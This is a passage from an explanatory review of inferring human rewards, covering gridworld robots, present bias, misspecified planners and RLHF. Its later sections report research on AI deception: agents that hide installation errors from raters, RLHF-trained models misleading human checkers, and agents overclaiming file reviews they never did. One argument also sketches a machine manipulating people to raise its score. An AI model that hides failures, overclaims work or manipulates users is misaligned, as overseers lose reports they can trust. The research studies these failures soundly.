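| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

The train example shows why the robot needs to know how the world works. A robot that penalizes all change immediately breaks the train to stop it from moving. A robot that simulates the past can tell that the train moves regardless of what Alice wants, so it gives no weight to the train's position.

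In the apple test, the basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The robot infers that she wants apples in the basket, so it picks more. Neither penalty could pass this test, because both only discourage change.

The robot inferred some wrong rewards even in tests it passed. In the battery test, one of two batteries is gone and the train is running. The robot concludes that Alice wants a running train and also that she dislikes batteries, since either would explain what it found. In the vase test, it gives carpets a small positive reward because most routes to Alice's door cross them. Neither error affected the robot's behaviour in these rooms, but a robot that believed Alice disliked batteries might throw out a drawer full of them.

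The failure in the last row follows from the calculation for a single vase. Alice started in one corner, and her shortest route went nowhere near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore gives the vase almost no weight and breaks it on the way to its own goal.

When the robot doesn't know where Alice started and considers every square equally likely, it avoids this vase. From some squares, her route would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase seems to show that she cares about it. The robot gets the right result, but only by considering trips Alice never made. If Alice had been indifferent and started in the same corner, she would also have left the vase intact, and the robot would have reached the same conclusion.

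### What the robot is told

Everything the robot infers depends on five things that Shah and colleagues supplied.

1. **Transition probabilities.** The robot has to know what happens without Alice's involvement. One that didn't know dust settles by itself could conclude that she wants a dusty vase. The unseen barrier is an error of the same kind.
2. **The time horizon T.** If the robot assumes too short a past, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a past, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates what Alice wants done. Someone who picks two apples in 100 periods can't want apples much. The battery test also suffers, because the robot has to suppose that Alice waited until the 98th period to supply the train. In these tests, a wrong T made the robot's performance no worse than following the designer's reward alone, but Shah and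 colleagues warn that this may not hold outside gridworlds.
3. **The starting state.** Two apples in the basket are weaker evidence if one may have been there already. Knowing the start also gives the robot a partial check on T, because a wrong T often makes it impossible to get from the start to x₀.
4. **The planner.** Alice follows the logit rule, knows how her room works and has no plans beyond the moment the robot arrives. A robot that arrived while she was redecorating could infer that she likes dust sheets on the furniture. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids assuming a particular planner, but it infers rewards from sequences of behaviour, not from one state.
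5. **The features.** With no restriction on the reward, the robot could explain any room by giving x₀ a reward of 1 and every other state 0. Features written by hand rule this out, but they also limit what the robot can learn. A robot with no feature for scratches on the floor can't learn that Alice avoids making them.

A list of state features also can't express a goal that depends on order, such as wiping the table before laying it. If the table was clean to begin with, it looks the same once laid whether or not someone wiped it first. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) study tasks with several stages, in which the reward depends on what the agent has already done. They work out which sequences of states, together with information about the agent's policy, are enough to learn the stages.

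Shah and colleagues point to another limit, which better assumptions about Alice would not remove. A method that looks for the results of human effort would not find people's preference for air that contains oxygen, because people did not put the oxygen there. Shah and colleagues think this limit matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

### Simulating backwards

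Working through every state is possible in a small grid but not for a robot with many joints. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the sum over pasts with a sample of them. They trained one neural network to predict which action led to a given state and another to predict the state before it. The program starts from x₀ and alternates between the two networks to produce a plausible past in reverse. It then simulates forwards from the beginning of that past, using the current θ, and adjusts θ until the features of the two simulations match.

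The program also learns its own features by training a network to compress and reconstruct states. Lindner and colleagues did not let the single state determine the features, because that would probably have produced the useless reward that gives 1 to x₀ and 0 to everything else. The program still needs a simulator of how the environment works, but it no longer needs a list of every state.

The experiments used simulated bodies: a pendulum to balance, a two-legged "cheetah" that runs, and a one-legged hopper. An expert program trained on the true reward supplied a single state, and the table shows the average true reward over three attempts to learn from that state. The simplest alternative leaves out the past and rewards the agent for staying close to the features of the observed state. The last column shows results for an imitation method that was also given the expert's action and the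 next state.

| | Expert | Simulate backwards | Stay close to the observed state | Imitate one transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, penalized for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The simple method had the higher average in three of the four tasks, although only the result for running backwards is clearly outside the margin of error. These states include the joints' speeds as well as their positions. Unlike a photograph of a room, a snapshot of a running cheetah therefore already shows that it is running and in which direction, so the program gains little by reconstructing how it got there.

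Simulating the past seems to help only on the pendulum task, and the evidence for that is thin. The average of 303 has a standard error of 299, which is what one good attempt and two complete failures would produce. Lindner and colleagues also had to add recordings of an expert balancing the pendulum to the training data, because random movements never keep it upright for long.

Two less ordinary skills provide better evidence. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance and move forward much as the original did, though it sometimes fell over. The simple method produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder, and the program needed 50 states to match it closely. Lindner and colleagues suggest that low joint speeds in the balancing state rule out a flip, while a mid-air state is consistent with many movements. They judged both skills by watching videos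 because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

They also tested the new program on the earlier gridworlds, using the original hand-written features. It recovered the right behaviour wherever the exact algorithm had, while the simple method failed in several rooms. Simulating the past is most useful in rooms like these, where one arrangement could have several histories.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The program assumes that rewards depend only on the state, so it cannot represent the effort of cleaning and would infer that Bob doesn't mind the mess. It also assumes that one person produced the state. In a shared house, a messy kitchen could reflect a disagreement about whose turn it is to clean, even if everyone wants it clean.

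### The state as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a simpler way to interpret the state of a room. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, whether or not the person thinks of it that way. Under this interpretation, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue, and someone who leaves a room in state x₀ has chosen x₀ over all the other states the room could be in.

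To compare these options, Jeon and colleagues give each state x a score R(x), which is the average total reward over all the pasts that end in x, counting each past equally. The probability of finding x₀ is then

P(x₀ | r) = exp[b R(x₀)] / Σ exp[b R(x)], summing over all states x in the set,

where b measures how reliably people choose the better option. Shah and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the pasts themselves. Jeon and colleagues describe the two formulas as almost the same, but they can give quite different answers.

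In the vase example, the two options are intact and broken. An indifferent person scores both equally, so the formula gives an intact vase a probability of 1/2, however many trips she has made. If a careful person would almost never choose the broken vase, the probability that Alice cares is 2/3 after either one trip or five, whereas the earlier calculation gave 0.97 after five. The formula models her as picking the final state directly, so it leaves out the repeated chances of an accident.

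The answer also depends on how finely the robot describes the options. If it distinguishes nine arrangements of the broken pieces, there are ten options, and an indifferent person would leave the vase intact 1/10 of the time. The probability that Alice cares rises to 0.91, although nothing about Alice or the vase has changed.

Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who gets the set of options wrong may infer a worse reward. For example, the hidden barrier made a broken vase impossible, so the set should contain only the intact vase and the probability should stay at 1/2. A robot that includes the broken vase will calculate 2/3.

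Their approach is useful because it puts different kinds of evidence in the same form. If each piece of evidence is independent given the reward, the robot can multiply the probabilities to combine the state of a room with demonstrations, corrections or answers to questions. Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot should ask Alice when the inferred reward conflicts with its instructions. If the robot asks whether she would rather have the vase intact or broken, the question puts both options in her choice set, so her answer is informative even if the barrier meant she could never have broken the vase herself.

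## People who plan badly or hold false beliefs

The robot that found the vase assumed that Alice planned sensibly and knew how her room worked. Most of the calculations so far relied on the same assumptions.

But people often repeat their mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a considered choice could predict the next one correctly and still be wrong about what the smoker wants.

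### One walk, several explanations

Evans and colleagues drew a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A walker sets out on the shortest route to the café but passes the second doughnut branch on the way, and stops there to eat. Someone who only wanted a doughnut would have gone to the first branch, which is closer to the start, and someone set on the café would have kept walking.

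The walker may like the second branch better than the first, may not know that the first is open, or may have meant to reach the café and given in to temptation. An app that recommends restaurants should suggest the second branch for someone who prefers it, the first for someone who didn't know it was open, and a different route to the café for someone who was tempted.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that evaluates all these explanations together. It describes a walker by tastes, beliefs about which places are open, the strength of temptation, the amount of random error, and whether the walker foresees being tempted. The program starts with every combination equally likely, within limits, and raises the probability of the combinations that make the observed walk likely.

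They then compared the program with people. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier trips to the café. These people rated temptation as the best explanation of the walk. For a second walk, which took a longer route to the café and avoided the doughnuts, they preferred the explanation that the walker was avoiding temptation. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. Like the program, they favoured tastes and false beliefs over temptation.

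In the last test, 50 people saw three trips, two ending with doughnuts and one at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A program that ignored temptation would have concluded that the walker preferred doughnuts. But the human figure is also consistent with guessing. Evans and colleagues give it a 95% margin of 7 points, which should be about 14 if each person answered once, and 50% is within either margin. Nobody could check whether the answers were right, because the walker was invented. The experiments show that the program makes roughly the same assumptions as people do, but not whether those assumptions are true.

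### Temptation as a second discount factor

Economists usually model temptation with a present-bias factor κ and a long-run discount factor δ. The agent gives an immediate reward full weight and a reward n periods away a weight of κδⁿ. (Most papers write κ as β, but this report uses β for the ordinary discount factor.) Suppose κ = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, and the agent can choose either a reward of 10 or a reward of 15 one period later.

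| | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period before the 10 is available | 0.57 × 10 = 5.7 | 0.54 × 15 = 8.1 | 15 |
| When the 10 is available | 10 | 0.57 × 15 = 8.6 | 10 |

The agent plans to wait but then doesn't. An agent with a single discount factor β would never change plans like this, because it compares 10 with 15β however far away the rewards are.

An analyst who sees only the final choices, and assumes κ = 1 and δ = 0.95, will estimate the later reward as 9 instead of 15. With taste shocks of unit size, both values imply that the agent takes the earlier reward of 10 about 81% of the time. But if the agent could make a binding choice one period ahead, it would choose the later reward about 92% of the time, while the analyst would predict 20%.

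Estimating a single discount factor doesn't solve this, because the estimate would be 0.57 from choices between now and next period but 0.91 from choices between now and 12 periods away.

The same arithmetic explains why temptation ranked low as an explanation for the doughnut walk. If the doughnut is worth 10 and the café is one period further on, the walker sets out for the café only if the café is worth more than 10/0.95 = 10.5, and gives in to the doughnut only if the café is worth less than 10/0.57 = 17.5. Temptation can therefore explain the walk without random error only if the café is worth between 10.5 and 17.5.

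This walker is naive, meaning that they plan without foreseeing their change of mind. A sophisticated agent foresees it and may take a longer route. An observer therefore needs to know how well people predict their own behaviour, as well as how strongly they favour the present.

### Estimating the two factors

In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) study when choices can reveal both κ and δ. They assume that the agent is sophisticated and that one action always has a reward of zero. Even then, for any values of κ and δ, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the choices. They therefore use exclusion restrictions, as in the earlier section on β, and need at least two because both κ and δ are unknown.

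Their simplest example has three periods. In the second, the agent weighs the last period's rewards by κδ, so a restriction there reveals the product of the two factors. More restrictions in the second period would only reveal the same product. A restriction in the first period adds information because the agent then cares about two future periods, and a reward in the third counts δ times as much as one in the second, regardless of κ. Together, the two restrictions therefore separate κ from δ, provided that the states they compare offer different enough prospects.

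Longer problems can have several solutions. If one restriction applies with m periods left and the other with n, at most m × n pairs of factors fit, except in special cases where infinitely many do.

In practice, the two factors are hard to estimate separately. The pairs (κ, δ) = (0.6, 0.95), (0.7, 0.81) and (1, 0.57) all give next period a weight of 0.57. They differ only in the weight on the period after that, which is 0.54, 0.46 or 0.32. In simulations of the three-period problem, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product κδ precisely, but neither factor separately. They suggest looking instead for people who willingly restrict their own future choices, for example by locking away savings. Such choices show that people expect to change their minds, and an exclusion restriction captures this expectation poorly.

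In 2015, Fang and Wang published a model of women's decisions about mammograms that allowed for present bias and partial naivety, along with a proof that exclusion restrictions identify it. According to Abbring and colleagues, a separate comment by Abbring and Daljord showed that the main claim has no implications for identifying the model and that the proof is incorrect and incomplete. They also object that Fang and Wang relied on a theorem about a different kind of problem to establish that a solution exists. The model could still be identified even if the proof is flawed, and Abbring and colleagues think their own results may support identification, although their method does not readily extend to naive agents. For naive agents, they cite narrower results, including one for a three-period model of the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets.

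### Beliefs and rewards

A walker who doesn't know that the nearer doughnut shop is open may plan perfectly well but use the wrong transition probabilities. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes a similar problem for someone steering a robotic arm with unfamiliar controls. If the robot assumes the person understands the controls, it may infer the wrong goal from the arm's movements.

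In the equation from the bus engine section, r_a = (I − βF_a)V + log p_a, F_a should then stand for what the agent believes. Consider again the patient owner who thinks that new engines age with probability 1/10 per period when the true figure is 1/2. He replaces 70% of old engines and 1% of new ones. Let q be the probability he believes in. With β = 0.9, Rust's two restrictions and correct beliefs about everything else, his choices imply

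replacement cost = 4.6 + 3.8q

extra cost of running an old engine = 1.6 + 3.8q.

Any q from 0 to 1 fits perfectly, so the replacement cost could be anything from 4.6 to 8.5. The observer in the first section went wrong by setting q to 1/2.

One outside fact is enough here. If invoices show that a replacement costs 5, and the observer knows how many dollars one unit of taste shock is worth, the observer can conclude that q is 1/10. The observer could instead ask the owner how long he expects an engine to last, or tell him the true rate and watch what he does. If the owner believes the rate, he will start to replace 38% of old engines and 2.3% of new ones, and the observer can then calculate the rewards with q = 1/2.

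One fact is enough only because just one belief is in doubt. In Rust's model, an owner could be wrong about the probability of moving from any of 90 mileage intervals to any other after either action. That makes 16,020 independent beliefs, with only 90 choice probabilities to infer them from. Even an observer who knew every reward would need to assume that the beliefs follow some simple pattern. In the tennis study from the first section, the researchers knew the reward and could limit the unknown beliefs to how well each kind of serve would work.

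### Dropping every assumption about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about the planner. They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible state, so more data cannot help. The observer has to find a planner and a reward that together explain this behaviour.

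Any reward will do. For each one, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Other pairs are less trivial. Without taste shocks, the patient owner from the first section would replace every old engine and no new ones. At least three kinds of owner would behave this way:

| Owner | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Old engines cost 2, replacements cost 5 | Picks the plan with the highest total reward |
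| Anti-rational | Old engines bring 2, replacements bring 5 | Picks the plan with the lowest total reward |
| Indifferent | Always zero | Follows a fixed habit |

The rational and anti-rational owners would also respond identically to better oil, flatter roads or any other change, so observing them in several environments doesn't help, although it removed most of the ambiguity in the earlier section on buses. But a machine that took over the maintenance would have to minimize costs for the rational owner and maximize them for the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

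Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. The indifferent pair is almost as simple as the behaviour, because its program only has to store the behaviour and ignore the reward. Turning a rational owner into an anti-rational one takes two minus signs, so those two pairs are about equally simple.

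These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also try measures that count a program's running time and find that similar tricks work.

They then conjecture that any description of a person we would accept is much more complex than the indifferent pair. They argue that it has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay, and why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, and even for one person from day to day. Even if the conjecture were false and the correct pair were among the simplest, its opposite would be too, so the problem would remain.

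The ambiguity could also give a machine a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a machine assigns a 99% probability to one reward being what a person really wants, and 1% to another that is very easy to achieve. If it manipulated the person into pursuing the second reward, they would get 8 instead of 10 by the first reward, but 400 by the second. Manipulation would then have an expected score of 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 400 = 11.92, which is more than 10. If the person plans badly, the machine could achieve a higher score even by the first reward if it took over their decisions.

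### Which assumptions would help

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. An observer who assumes that people don't systematically choose what they like least can rule out the anti-rational owner. But that assumption doesn't help with the present-biased agent, because a later reward of 15 with κ = 0.6 and one of 9 with κ = 1 explain the same choices, and both describe a recognizable person.

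Looking inside the planner might help us recover the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could read her program and found that it calculated the odds from the cards and called when they favoured her, we would conclude that she wanted the money. This works only if we know what the variables in her program stand for, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

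Observers can also learn someone's biases from tasks in which they know the reward. For instance, they could offer people $10 now or $15 later, estimate κ from the choices, and use it to interpret choices about food. This assumes that κ is the same for money and food. Suppose it is 0.6 for money but 0.4 for food. An observer who uses 0.6 for both will infer that a later meal worth $15 to the person is worth only $10. The observer can't detect this error from choices about food, because they don't know what the meals are worth to the person.

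Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach on simulated agents with five kinds of bias. One version learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, while the other started from a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Both did better on average than assuming a fixed planner. Assuming perfect choices failed when the agents made random errors, as did assuming random errors when they made none. The simulated agents kept the same bias in every task, which people may not do. Hong and colleagues report that biases were difficult to learn in this study without prior knowledge.

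When inferring a person's rewards, knowing how they are biased may matter more than whether they are biased. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared inference that used the correct model of the person's planning with inference that always assumed ordinary noisy choice. Using the wrong model made inference much worse than the irrationality itself did, and some biases even made the reward easier to infer. In one example, a walker who plans only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to enter the plan. An observer who assumes full foresight concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, or better. An observer who knows how far ahead the walker plans doesn't make this mistake.

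### Which errors are harmless

No model of a person's planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless under two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to lead to the same best behaviour as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

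| Planner the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the full order |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None |
| Takes better actions more often, and values the future as if all later choices will be the best | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong level of randomness |
| The standard logit model | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong level of randomness |

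The present-biased agent fails even the lenient condition in the second row. The 15 is the better choice under the long-run discount factor, but the agent takes the 10 more often.

None of these models guarantees the correct optimal behaviour if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. This result counts any difference, however small, as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error using a distance between rewards. The distance ignores differences that don't affect the ranking of behaviour, such as potential shaping and scale. It is 0 if two rewards rank all behaviour the same way, 1 if they rank it in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

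They prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor β can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. For example, suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or through B. If the reward for going from A to B rises by 950 and the reward for going from B to C falls by 1,000, the changes cancel for an agent with β = 0.95, since 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. An observer who assumes β = 0.95 therefore can't tell the new reward from the old. But if the true factor is 0.94, the new reward raises the value of the route through B by 950 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 10. This reverses any preference for the direct route smaller than 10, and larger changes of the same kind would reverse larger preferences.

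They prove the same for transition probabilities when rewards can depend on the next state, because of the ambiguity described in the section on two environments. An observer who thinks a new engine is equally likely to stay new or age would expect a bonus of 100 for staying new and a penalty of 100 for aging to cancel out. If engines actually age with probability 0.49, the bonus and penalty together add 2 to the average reward, and larger amounts would add more.

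Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. An agent who cares very little about anything behaves almost exactly like one with the opposite, equally weak preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed behaviour is even slightly wrong. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

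### Why small errors often stay small

These theorems describe the worst reward that fits, and restrictions on the reward can rule that reward out. In the first section, Rust's two restrictions put the replacement cost at 3.74 + 1.40β. Assuming β = 0.90 when it is really 0.89 changes the estimated cost by only 0.014. If the owner believes that engines age with probability 0.49 instead of 0.50, the estimate changes by about 0.025. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions could avoid their negative results, but point out that the true reward has to satisfy those restrictions. The scrap-value example showed what happens when the true reward violates them.

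Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion partly because they assume from the start that the data identify the reward. They do show that when actions are continuous, someone's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But this only happens if the person deviates at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

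They then add a condition, called strong log-concavity, on how choice probabilities vary with the unknown parameters of the reward. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour,

where c measures how sharply the data distinguish between different parameters. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A better model of people therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error.

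Hong and colleagues also bound this divergence for someone who uses a different discount factor from the one the observer assumes. With A actions and rewards no larger than R in size, the divergence is at most

2AR |β − β′| / [(1 − β)(1 − β′)].

For the engine owner, with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is 18, while the actual divergence is about 0.0001. The formula shows that the error shrinks as the two factors approach each other, but it is far too loose to estimate the error's size. Skalse and Abate also object that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that a small difference in parameters can reverse the ranking of behaviour. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could lead to a catastrophic error that goes unnoticed.

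Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic view for simple rewards. In three gridworlds, simulated walkers either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In both cases, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed planner was made more like these players.

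In each of these tests, the reward had only one unknown number. In Lunar Lander it was the position of the landing pad, and the observer already knew that the players wanted to land on it.

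## Human raters who see only part of the outcome

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A program estimates a reward from many such comparisons, and further training adjusts the chatbot to earn more of it. Because the chatbot produces what the rater sees, it can learn to change the evidence instead of the outcome.

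### Comparisons as discrete choices

The usual model of a comparison is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r_a(x) is the rater's reward from answer a to prompt x, the rater prefers a to b with probability

exp r_a(x) / [exp r_a(x) + exp r_b(x)].

This is the logit formula with two options and no future rewards. The log odds of choosing a over b equal r_a(x) − r_b(x), so unlimited comparisons identify the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no comparison, so one number per prompt remains undetermined, just as one number per state did for bus engines.

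The gap is harmless if the chatbot only has to answer the prompts it receives. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from the original model. The best trained model then satisfies

trained(a | x) ∝ original(a | x) exp[r_a(x)/τ],

and a constant added to every answer cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

The missing number matters when an answer affects which prompt comes next. Suppose a full answer is worth 3 and ends the conversation. A vague answer is worth 1 and leads the user to ask a second question, where the best reply is also worth 1, so the full answer is better by 3 to 2. But a reward that adds 5 to every reply to the second question fits the comparisons equally well. A chatbot trained to maximize that reward over the whole conversation would give the vague answer, for a total of 7 instead of 3.

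Comparing whole conversations would avoid this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a result by Skalse and colleagues that comparisons between complete sequences of states determine the total reward of every sequence up to one constant, which is enough to determine the best behaviour. The result assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, an assumption about the planner that their choices alone cannot establish. It also assumes that raters see everything that happened.

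### A clean log with two explanations

Lang and colleagues drop the second assumption. In their model, the rater sees only an observation of each sequence, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares the average rewards under that belief. The training program treats the rater as fully informed, so it learns how good each outcome looks to the rater.

One example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. In a simplified version, the rater reads only the installation log and believes that 10% of logs without errors conceal a failure. If a success is worth 4 and a concealed failure is worth −3, the rater values a log without errors at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−3) = 3.3.

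| Outcome | What the log shows | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | No error | 4 | 3.3 |
| Installation fails and the agent hides the error | No error | −3 | 3.3 |
| Installation fails and the agent shows the error | An error | −1 | −1 |

If half of all installations fail, an agent that always shows errors earns an average true reward of 1.5, and one that always hides them earns 0.5. Under the learned reward, the averages are 1.15 and 3.3, so training favours hiding errors.

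More suspicion helps only if the rater believes that over 71% of clean logs conceal a failure. Below that, hiding an error still looks better than showing it. Even a rater who knows that this agent hides every error, and so correctly puts the figure at 50%, values a clean log at 0.5 and a visible error at −1. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows which policy produced each log. Such a rater would give the honest agent's clean logs the full 4 and rank the two agents correctly on average.

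### Hiding errors and working to impress

Hiding errors is an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better than the truly best policy because it makes the rater overestimate its performance more. The second failure they describe is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward to stop the rater from underestimating its performance.

For example, suppose that a successful installation normally leaves no message. The installation is worth 4 if the agent works quietly and 3 if it prints a long, unwanted report. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and also leaves no message. If the rater thinks a silent log means success less than 75% of the time, silence looks worth less than 3, so training favours the long report. If the rater is more trusting, silence looks best, but the agent can also get it by doing nothing, so no level of trust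 makes the quiet installation the clear winner. If the installation might produce a visible error, doing nothing is the safer way to get a silent log.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. They assume that the same state always produces the same observation. The proof rests on the identity

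apparent reward − true reward = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The selected policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the best policy, so apparent reward minus true reward is larger for the selected policy. Either its overestimate must be larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate must be smaller, which is overjustification. The result also covers direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without first estimating a reward.

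### What stays unknown when beliefs are known

A more careful trainer could allow for the rater's beliefs. In the installation example, the comparisons put a clean log 4.3 above a visible error. A trainer who knows about the 10% can therefore write

0.9 × (gain from success) + 0.1 × (gain from hiding an error) = 4.3,

where both gains are relative to showing the error. The true gains are 5 and −2, but 4 and 7 fit just as well. An agent trained on the second pair would try to fail so that it could hide the failure.

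Lang and colleagues characterize this ambiguity in general. Let G list the total reward of every sequence, and let B be the table of the rater's beliefs, with one row per observation. Another list G̃ fits the same comparisons if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with BG′ = 0,

where c is a constant and G′ is itself a sum of rewards for individual states. In words, the error G′ averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. Potential shaping never changes the best behaviour in the environment that produced the data, but this ambiguity can.

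Sometimes the only such G′ is zero, because the same state rewards have to account for many different logs. Raters with different beliefs can also help, as the second bus route did. If a second group wants the same things but suspects that 30% of clean logs hide errors, it will rate a clean log only 2.9 above a visible error. Solving the two groups' equations together gives gains of 5 and −2. Letting raters see a few hidden errors in full would also work, and would not require knowing anyone's beliefs.

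Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But the error in the reward can still be a large multiple of the error in the beliefs. For example, if a trainer thinks the first group suspects 15% of clean logs and the true figure is 10%, the trainer will estimate the gain from hiding an error as −3.6 instead of −2.

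Lang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters with known beliefs. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong action in all four cases, while the version that accounted for the raters' beliefs led to the right one in three. The fourth failed because of the remaining ambiguity, and they attribute one of the successes to luck. With real people, the trainer would first have to find out what raters believe. Since nobody has beliefs about the entire state of a computer, they suggest modelling raters' expectations about a few important features. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach, and its guarantee also depends on whether the assumed belief model covers the true one.

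### Raters who want different things

Developers usually fit one reward to comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for students with low incomes.

Suppose that 80% of raters lose 1 from an answer that mentions the grant and 20% gain 20. The average gain is 3.2. If the 20% gained only 2, there would be an average loss of 0.4. When everyone picks the answer they prefer, 80% vote against the answer that mentions the grant in both cases, so we cannot tell from the comparisons whether mentioning it does more good than harm. Adding taste shocks hardly helps, because that answer would get 42% of the votes in the first case and 39% in the second. Siththaranjan and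 colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from pooled comparisons.

They also show that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the usual method instead ranks answers by their average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B comes first even though most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. Raters can also exploit this rule. If the majority pretended to like B least, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would come first.

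Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both gave the harmful answer the higher score on 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its estimated distribution cut this to 13% or 20%, depending on the version of the method, and reduced accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. Without this scoring rule, both versions did worse than the ordinary model. The test used ready-made pairs of answers, so it does not show how a chatbot trained on these rewards would behave.

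### Measuring the effect in language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people's approval rate for wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming.

Newer models do longer jobs that a user cannot easily watch. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files containing planted defects. They compared each final report with the record of files the agent had opened. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading.

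| | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
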